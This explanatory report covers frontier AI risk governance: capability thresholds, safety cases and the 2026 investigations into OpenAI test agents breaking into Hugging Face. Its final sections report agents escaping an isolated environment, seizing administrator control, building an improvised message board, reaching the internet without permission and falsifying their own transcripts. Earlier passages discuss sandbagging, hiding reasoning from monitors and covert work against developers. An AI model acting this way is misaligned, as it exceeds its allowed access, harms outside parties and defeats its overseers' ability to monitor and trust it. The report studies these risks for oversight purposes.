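Most of the levels describe only what a model can do, but Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) also depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act covertly. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not as a homework tutor. This threshold is closer to a risk model than a pure test of ability, though it requires the company to track who has given the model access to what.

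Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons also correspond to different paths to harm. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. At the higher level, a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Here Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, developing weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

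In 2025, the higher level was defined by whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to match more closely the path it was worried about. The newer wording is clearer, but assessors still can't directly observe whether a model meets it, because no one will let a well-funded team try to build a weapon. Instead, they have to test separate steps and judge whether a team could put them together.

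### Deciding when the tests are uncertain

Developers usually begin with quick tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't find known flaws in a practice network is unlikely to find unknown ones in a hospital's network, so failing the test helps rule out the ability. Passing doesn't prove the model has the ability, since the hospital's network may be far harder to attack. OpenAI therefore also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations.

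A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, a process developers call elicitation. If a model breaks into the practice network in 10% of its attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic (2026) records in a log of changes to its policy that in October 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later, with better techniques and software.

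A safety margin puts the alarm below the dangerous level so that the developer has time to prepare. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish such a margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and judged the danger minimal because abilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but it is now a weaker general defence of margins, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of the company's risk assessment.

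A developer that can no longer rule out that a model has an ability may act as though it does. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Acting early can restrict legitimate users unnecessarily, but waiting for proof can leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

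### The finding on Astra

OpenAI applied this approach to Astra, then one of its upcoming models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber-attacks. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert advice. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

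On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. It needed suitable tools and access, but no human to direct the individual steps. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The first announcement came 25 days before the final one. A company that waited for a definite result would have treated Astra as a less dangerous model during those days, while its employees and test systems were already using it. A numerical estimate of risk would probably have been less useful, because OpenAI defines Critical abilities as those that create new kinds of danger, and these have no past rate of attacks to multiply.

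The finding established what Astra could do, but not what would happen if OpenAI released it. To estimate that, a risk model would also have to include how many attackers would gain access, whether they could get past the safeguards, and whether defenders would use similar tools to repair the flaws first.

OpenAI had also left open much of what it would do at this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the second version, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. It had committed to having safeguards during development, but not to particular ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework more than a year later, with Astra close to the threshold. New monitoring was adding a computing overhead of about 20%. A threshold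 gives less protection if the developer has to design the safeguards after a model has reached it.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers two situations. In the first, AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI abilities improve twice as fast as would be expected without AI's help, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the speedup. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if the basic ingredients of progress would normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold.

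On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on how fast it is progressing overall and on the models it expects to build, not on the models it already has. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not believe the model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the assessment covered only Mythos 5.2, while the statement to the regulator was a forecast of the company's progress.

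*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR, an outside organisation, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold compares its progress with the rate expected without AI's help, not with the previous year's rate. Someone has to estimate what the rate would be without AI, so the measurement depends on a counterfactual much like those in a risk model.

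Under version 3.4, if a model crosses this threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information, an outside reviewer must examine the full report. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company also has a significant lead, so a finding about future models doesn't by itself require a delay.

### What the law requires

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, as METR quotes it, a company must define measurable tiers for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk or evidence about a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

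This last condition prevents a company from running out of warning levels, but OpenAI may already have run out. The highest of OpenAI's three cyber tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same abilities that the company found in Astra. If the two definitions mean the same thing, OpenAI needs a fourth tier. The company also lists harmful manipulation as a serious risk but gives no tiers for it, which is hard to reconcile with the Code.

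The Code expects companies to model risks as well as test for abilities. OpenAI says its risk modelling influences how it evaluates models before release, and that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. Its modelling of manipulation is still at an early stage, and it thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. That is plausible, since the success of an influence campaign depends heavily on its audience and scale.

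Enforcement depends largely on the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Signatories to the EU Code have to give theirs to the EU's AI Office. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company is less likely to violate a vague framework, so this kind of law may encourage vagueness unless regulators also judge the content.

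### How SaferAI rated the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. The team explained each score and recorded quotations from the framework.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in decision-making and oversight, where the median was 20% and the best practices together would have earned 75%.

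Risk modelling belongs to the part on identifying risks, which had the lowest median, 16%. The best practices in that part would have earned only 47%. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. By this measure, most companies had followed Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely on capability thresholds, but had not first set the risk limits that were supposed to justify them.

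The ratings have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what the companies do, and looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. Their standard follows an earlier proposal that one of them led, and a company could reasonably argue that some nuclear practices don't suit AI. Anthropic has also replaced the policy they rated. These limits don't account for the low scores for risk tolerance, because a reader can check whether a document contains a probability.

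### Is ability the right thing to measure?

Some failures don't require remarkable ability. The coding agent that shortened a company's backup period would have scored well below any threshold for cyber-attacks, and the customer would still have lost its records. METR found that the most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyber-attacks and automated AI research. These may well be the most important dangers, but a developer can stay below every threshold and learn nothing about other dangers. In its August report, Anthropic at least states that its threat modelling is sufficient, so critics can challenge that claim. Safety cases, which OpenAI says it now requires (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), also include claims like this.

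Critics also object that companies can change their thresholds. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. When METR compared companies' frameworks later that year, Google DeepMind's included a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) recounts that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

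Some changes are improvements, and companies need to be able to revise thresholds that began as guesses. Anthropic's newer definition for biological weapons is more specific than the old one, and the company publishes a log of its revisions. But the change to its pause commitment reduced what the company had to do even if the danger stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that unless companies record and explain their changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

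The case for capability thresholds is that a developer can measure ability before an accident happens. Two experts' estimates of next year's ransomware losses may differ by a factor of ten, but both can agree that a model has just broken into a well-defended test system. Developers can also repeat the test on each new model, whereas a record of harm takes years to accumulate and may begin with a catastrophe. For catastrophic dangers, it makes sense to require safeguards on evidence of ability alone, even though some of the models subject to them would never have caused harm.

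This argument is much stronger for deciding when a company must investigate further or add protection than for showing that a model below the threshold is safe. A company under commercial pressure may test less thoroughly, just as it may choose low numbers in a risk estimate. A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, a possibility OpenAI lists among its research topics. Even a perfect test wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide this, and Anthropic itself says third parties should probably judge whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

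## What can a safety case show about a system in a stated context?

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough for the way people will use it. Engineers in older industries make this kind of argument in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction have since adopted them.

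*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that frontier AI developers write safety cases explaining why each system is safe enough to develop or to deploy in a particular way. "Safe enough" here means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case can't settle how much risk to accept, because someone has to decide that before the argument begins.

### The parts of the argument

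A safety case begins with a claim about a particular system, what people will use it for, and where. The developer splits this claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to check against evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. If a model answers all 500 test questions safely, the answers are evidence, but the developer also has to argue that the questions resemble the ones real users will ask.

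A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. A dangerous answer from the model counts against the claim itself. If all the testers work for the developer and think alike, the evidence is weaker, though the claim could still be true. Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was used in the safety cases for about three-quarters of British military aircraft in 2014.

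Suppose a furniture retailer wants an AI model to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns in a chat window. The model can read the help pages and the logged-in customer's orders, and write replies. It cannot run code, open websites or change anything, and staff handle all refunds. The retailer claims that the model is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm when used this way, and supports this with four narrower claims. The last column of the table shows what happens to each claim if the retailer later lets the same model issue refunds, run code and use the internet.

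| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | With tools and internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't change orders, payments or files | It has read-only access, and testers failed to get round this | Another program acts on its replies without a person checking them | False |
| It can't reveal one customer's data to another | The order system shows it only the logged-in customer's records | Two customers share an account | Doubtful, because it can send what it reads to outside websites |
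| Its mistakes rarely cause serious harm | Specialists graded 2,000 replies, and staff answer questions about recalled products | Few of the 2,000 replies concerned dangerous products | Unsupported, because nobody graded its actions |
| It gives criminals no significant help | It did badly on tests of hacking ability | The testers gave up too early | Unknown, because the testers ran it without tools |

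The first claim in the original case would hold for almost any model, however capable or badly behaved, because the retailer hasn't connected the model to anything it could change. Most of the safety comes from the setting and is lost when the setting changes. The retailer also faces new dangers that none of the four claims covers. A courier's website might contain a planted instruction, or the model's code might overload a supplier's server. The original case left out suppliers, so the retailer has to look for hazards again before it can write a new case.

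### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the safety of a model from the safety of a system in use. Upstream safety concerns the model before anyone has built a product on it, including whether it could help someone make a weapon or could evade human control. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system for the setting where people will use it. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. A safety case for using the robot in a factory would be of little use in a care home, because the risks and safeguards differ. In the care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before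 they start work.

How dangerous an AI model's abilities are also depends on how they are used. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might use the copies to attack a company, search for signs of cancer, or draw pictures of cats. McDermid and his colleagues conclude that, from a downstream point of view, nobody can assess the benefit or risk of such an ability apart from its application.

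Car engineers have a procedure for assessing a part without knowing where it will go. Their international standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on the safety of a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or some other combination. Analysing every possible layout was harder than analysing one car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

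In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can bound an AI system's risk without first defining its operating domain. She adapts the idea from self-driving cars, where an operational design domain specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A manufacturer can test a car in those conditions, such as rain on a motorway, but a general-purpose model has no such limits on its use.

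### Arguing across many uses

Developers can reply that some arguments cover many uses at once. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

The best reply to Khlaaf is to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If a model can't find an unknown security flaw even with the best tools and unlimited attempts, it can't find one for a hospital, a bank or a furniture retailer, so the developer doesn't need to list every place it might be used. An argument from safeguards can also cover many uses if everyone reaches the model through the developer's own service. The developer can then define the context as any use that passes through its filters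 and account checks. The safeguards argument fails once people can download the model and remove the safeguards.

Both arguments work only for a harm that the developer has named. A developer may be able to show that its model can't design a new weapon in any setting, but the model could still wrongly tell a customer that a recalled cot is safe. Khlaaf is right about the total risk of a general-purpose model, but developers can still reasonably make claims about particular catastrophes.

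Goemans and colleagues set out an inability argument for cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The main claim is that the model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer describes how such abilities could lead to harm, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each attack, and decides how to test the model on them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the real attacks. The conclusion follows only if the list of attacks leaves out nothing important, the tasks are no harder than the attacks, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

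Some models are now too capable for this argument. OpenAI cannot make it for Astra, which the company has found to have critical cyber capabilities. Weeks before the final finding, OpenAI had applied its strictest controls to Astra and paused many tasks until their computing environments met a new standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to do damage, so it needed evidence that the controls worked, and it did not yet have enough.

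An inability argument may still work for a smaller model or a different danger, but it has to be made again for each new model. A developer that can't make this argument needs more information about the context, because inability is mostly a fact about the model, while a safeguard's strength depends on who is trying to get past it and what the model can reach. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model will act as its developers intend). As the model gains broader access, its alignment and the controls on the whole system matter more. Khlaaf's objection therefore becomes harder to avoid as models become more capable.

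### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. They object mainly that frontier AI safety cases tend to begin when a model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues that release is safe. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

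A system's design affects what its developer can claim about it. A retailer that designed its chat model with read-only access can explain why the model won't change an order. If the retailer had instead given it full access and watched it behave well in 2,000 conversations, the retailer would have only the limited assurance that failure-free tests provide.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how the inability template connects its claims and evidence. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack, and the evidence sits directly beneath it, with no argument for why such evidence would be enough. Without that argument, readers can't challenge the reasoning that links the two.

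Feakins and colleagues also find the definitions of harm inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. This limit could be reasonable, since developers have limited time, but a fault that could cause a catastrophe may cause small losses first, and a developer that records only catastrophic hazards could miss the warning.

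Their alternative begins with the system, its context and its hazards. Developers should remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. They should then record the risk that remains, and a named "risk owner" should decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records all this from the start of development until the system is retired. The safety case presents the results, so developers should start looking for hazards before they write it.

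To illustrate, they sketch a GSN argument about two hazardous events, one in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims and one in which it helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each event, they group the evidence into what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The weapons branch might begin with the choice of training data, continue with training the model to refuse certain requests, and end with monitoring.

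The sketch's top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the sketch covers only two ways this could happen. Its evidence comes from published research on various models and techniques, so it isn't a safety case for any real product. A developer who copied it would have to narrow the top claim or analyse many more hazards.

It is also hard to decide when to stop reducing a risk. Under the British regulatory principle "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues note that human extinction seems to have infinite severity, which leads to the same difficulty as Pascal's mugging. Although they suggest that the principle eases this difficulty, it doesn't help much, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Someone still has to assign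 extinction a finite value or set a limit on its probability.

### Adding up confidence

The retailer's new case will need more claims than its first one. Suppose it needs ten, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. An assessor who found nothing to worry about in any one claim should therefore have serious doubts about the whole.

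Usually, nobody knows how the claims depend on one another. Each has a 5% chance of being false. If they would all be false in the same circumstances, the chance that something is wrong with the argument is still only 5%. If no two could ever be false together, the ten chances add up to 50%. For *n* claims that each have probability *p*, the limits are

1 − n(1 − p) ≤ P(all true) ≤ p

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative. For the retailer, this gives anywhere from 50% to 95%. With 20 claims the lower limit would be zero, although the assessor was just as sure of each one.

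To be at least 95% sure that all ten claims are true without knowing how they are related, the assessor would need to be 99.5% sure of each. That is possible for the claim that a model has read-only access, since engineers can inspect the settings. It is much harder for the claim that testers have drawn out everything the model can do. More work on the easier claims won't make up for a weak one. If nine claims are certain and the tenth is 70% likely, the argument is 70% likely to hold.

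None of these figures is the probability of an accident. If there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false, the chance of an accident may be lower, because the system may be safe for reasons the developer didn't give. To estimate the risk, the assessor also has to judge how likely harm would be if the argument failed, as in the calculation for the particle accelerator.

Dependence can make ten necessary claims more likely to all be true than if they were independent, but it makes several layers of protection less useful than they appear, as when the coding agent's credentials also gave access to the backups. McDermid and colleagues suggest assessing the safeguards on AI models with the methods safety engineers use for such shared failures. An engineer would ask, for example, whether two filters use the same underlying model or learned from the same examples.

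An earlier Google DeepMind framework proposed a safety case for keeping incidents below a set number. McDermid and colleagues argue that the only acceptable number of catastrophes would seem to be zero. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, since several would have to fail before anyone came to harm. Such events are frequent enough to measure, but the number of harmful requests that get through still depends on whether the safeguards fail together.

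### Does writing the case make people stop looking?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, who developed STAMP, argues that engineers writing a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe, because that is what they have to show. This confirmation bias can lead to premature closure, where a team stops searching for hazards because its argument looks complete. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

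The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod illustrates her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the type. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case. Safety engineers call this kind of bureaucratic exercise, which confirms what everyone already believes, "paper safety".

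Feakins and colleagues find the same concern among AI researchers. One, Ryan Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They also criticise Bowen and colleagues for reading an old British military standard as allowing testing to stop once there is one compelling case, when the military actually keeps evaluating its equipment until retirement. If researchers can make this mistake, a company under pressure to release a product could too.

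Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. Even if the maker of the coding agent proved that no deletion command reaches a live database without approval, a customer could still lose records through a shortened backup period. And if a safety case doesn't estimate how often harm will occur, a regulator can't use it to compare several systems or add up their risks. Developers need the risk model first, to decide which claims are worth defending.

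These objections are convincing against a safety case that one team writes at the end of a project, but weaker when somebody else has the job of finding fault. The retailer could ask an engineer who didn't build the chat system to list defeaters, and require an answer to each. If the engineer objects that few of the graded replies were about dangerous products, the retailer might grade another 500 that are. If it has no good answer to a defeater, it should narrow the claim, change the system or record the doubt as part of the remaining risk. Nobody can show that a list of defeaters is complete, but a critic has a different purpose from the author, which is most of what Leveson asks for.

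### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers may notice assumptions that everyone in a company shares. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026 to examine its models and safeguards, work OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether a model could covertly work against its developers. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning behind it.

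The evidence for these claims overlaps. If a model can hide its reasoning, the last claim is false, and a clean record from internal use is also weaker evidence because nobody would have seen an attempt that left no other trace. Clean test results are weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. Evidence about training is therefore especially valuable because it doesn't depend on observing the model misbehave, though researchers may still misjudge what a given form of training encourages.

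OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is much better than a review that only the company sees, but outsiders may still have to take some conclusions on trust. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they don't get the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators in September.

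### Updating the case during use

A dynamic safety case is one the developer revises as evidence comes in from use. The retailer could attach a measurement to each claim and decide in advance what result would prompt a review. If its case assumes that one conversation in 1,000 concerns a recalled product, and a new recall raises this to one in 50, the retailer needs to review the claim about harmful mistakes. It also needs to review that claim if the model's provider replaces the model, even if the retailer itself changes nothing.

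Something similar happened at OpenAI in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. During that use, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A safety case based on the earlier tests would have been wrong, and employees discovered the failures before outside customers had the model.

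Updating a safety case helps only with failures that someone can see and that leave time to respond. It would be of little use for a claim that a model can't help make a weapon, because the first evidence against the claim once the model is in use might be an attack. The developer needs strong evidence for such a claim before it gives anyone access.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) extended the idea from release to training. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would be as good as a safety case. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each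 level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

During testing in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case for release would have come too late to prevent that. A safety case for training has to cover a model that is still changing, and the developer can't test the finished version beforehand, so the claims are mostly about the training process and its surroundings.

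OpenAI's technical guidelines amount to three general claims: that the training does not reward harmful or deceptive shortcuts, that the model cannot reach systems outside its test environment, and that monitors will notice a serious violation soon enough for someone to stop it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures that include checks on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. These records would help investigators as well as the people defending the safety case.

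卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the guidelines also require another team member to write a dissent pointing out any holes in the case and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

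The dissent directly addresses confirmation bias, and the pause plan gives a defeater practical consequences. Both are more useful than another page of favourable test results. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish the run, and the leader responsible for the run is also accountable for its safety case. OpenAI tries to change the incentives by including safety in performance reviews. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by thezvi, proposes also giving vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision doesn't depend on one level of management.

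A third group of guidelines covers investigations of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI wants researchers to run experiments that trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and wants companies to publish their findings. Companies could use these findings to correct the claims in the next safety case. thezvi would count an escape attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up, because a safety case that records only successful escapes would miss the evidence of failed attempts.

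He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about relying on a list of risks. OpenAI does ask whether the account of remaining risks is complete, but asking does not guarantee that it is.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or customers. In November OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. It also said frontier training should take place without live internet access. A model that behaves well without that access is in much the same position as the retailer's first chat model. Employees who give it tools and an internet connection will need new evidence about how it uses them.

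## What did the 2026 incident investigations show about the earlier risk assessments?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test was a risk assessment to find out how much harm the models could do, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products.

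The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to a store of stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already identified two of them as stolen and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies reached the same conclusion from separate records, so there is little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's.

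Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Astra, which OpenAI later placed at its Critical level, was not involved in the break-in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But another model from the same family took part in a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

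### Two reports on one break-in

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of an outside investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
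| Investigators | Company staff, with lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers | Three outside researchers |
| Terms | The company chose what to examine and publish | No payment, seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records | Six days on the premises, conversations with nine researchers, and data that OpenAI supplied |
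| Period | 20 April to 20 July, plus the clean-up | Formally 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | Security alerts, stored files, and a review of millions of training and test runs | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) gives the same dates in a short post with the same title as the full report, but a footnote in the full report puts the start of that period at 26 June. In practice the press account is close to right, because the team saw only one transcript from before 6 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dated the agents' behaviour to more than two months before the incident, and the table of events in OpenAI's report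 goes back further, covering three months.

The outside team's findings changed as its access grew. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. During a second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages and realised that most of the relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set. The team needed this set to discover that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts and to reconstruct the largest joint projects. If the investigation had stopped on 31 July as planned, its report would have described a simpler incident. In the first draft, the team did warn that it could draw no confident conclusions because it was unsure how OpenAI had selected the data and how much was missing.

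One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues are more positive. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without letting them note the removal, and they call the arrangement an excellent precedent. But they also admit they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything. Still, investigators who need a company's goodwill for future access have a reason to soften their criticism, which government investigators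 with legal powers do not.

### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI's table begins on 20 April, when agents first left an unexpected file on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 12 May an agent used the service to leave a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed activity on the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

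On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down. Staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

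Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Some of this judgement may reflect the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. The staff on call on 27 June saw odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own network, during a test in which it was to be expected, and did not know that a break-in at another company would follow two weeks later. OpenAI says only that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

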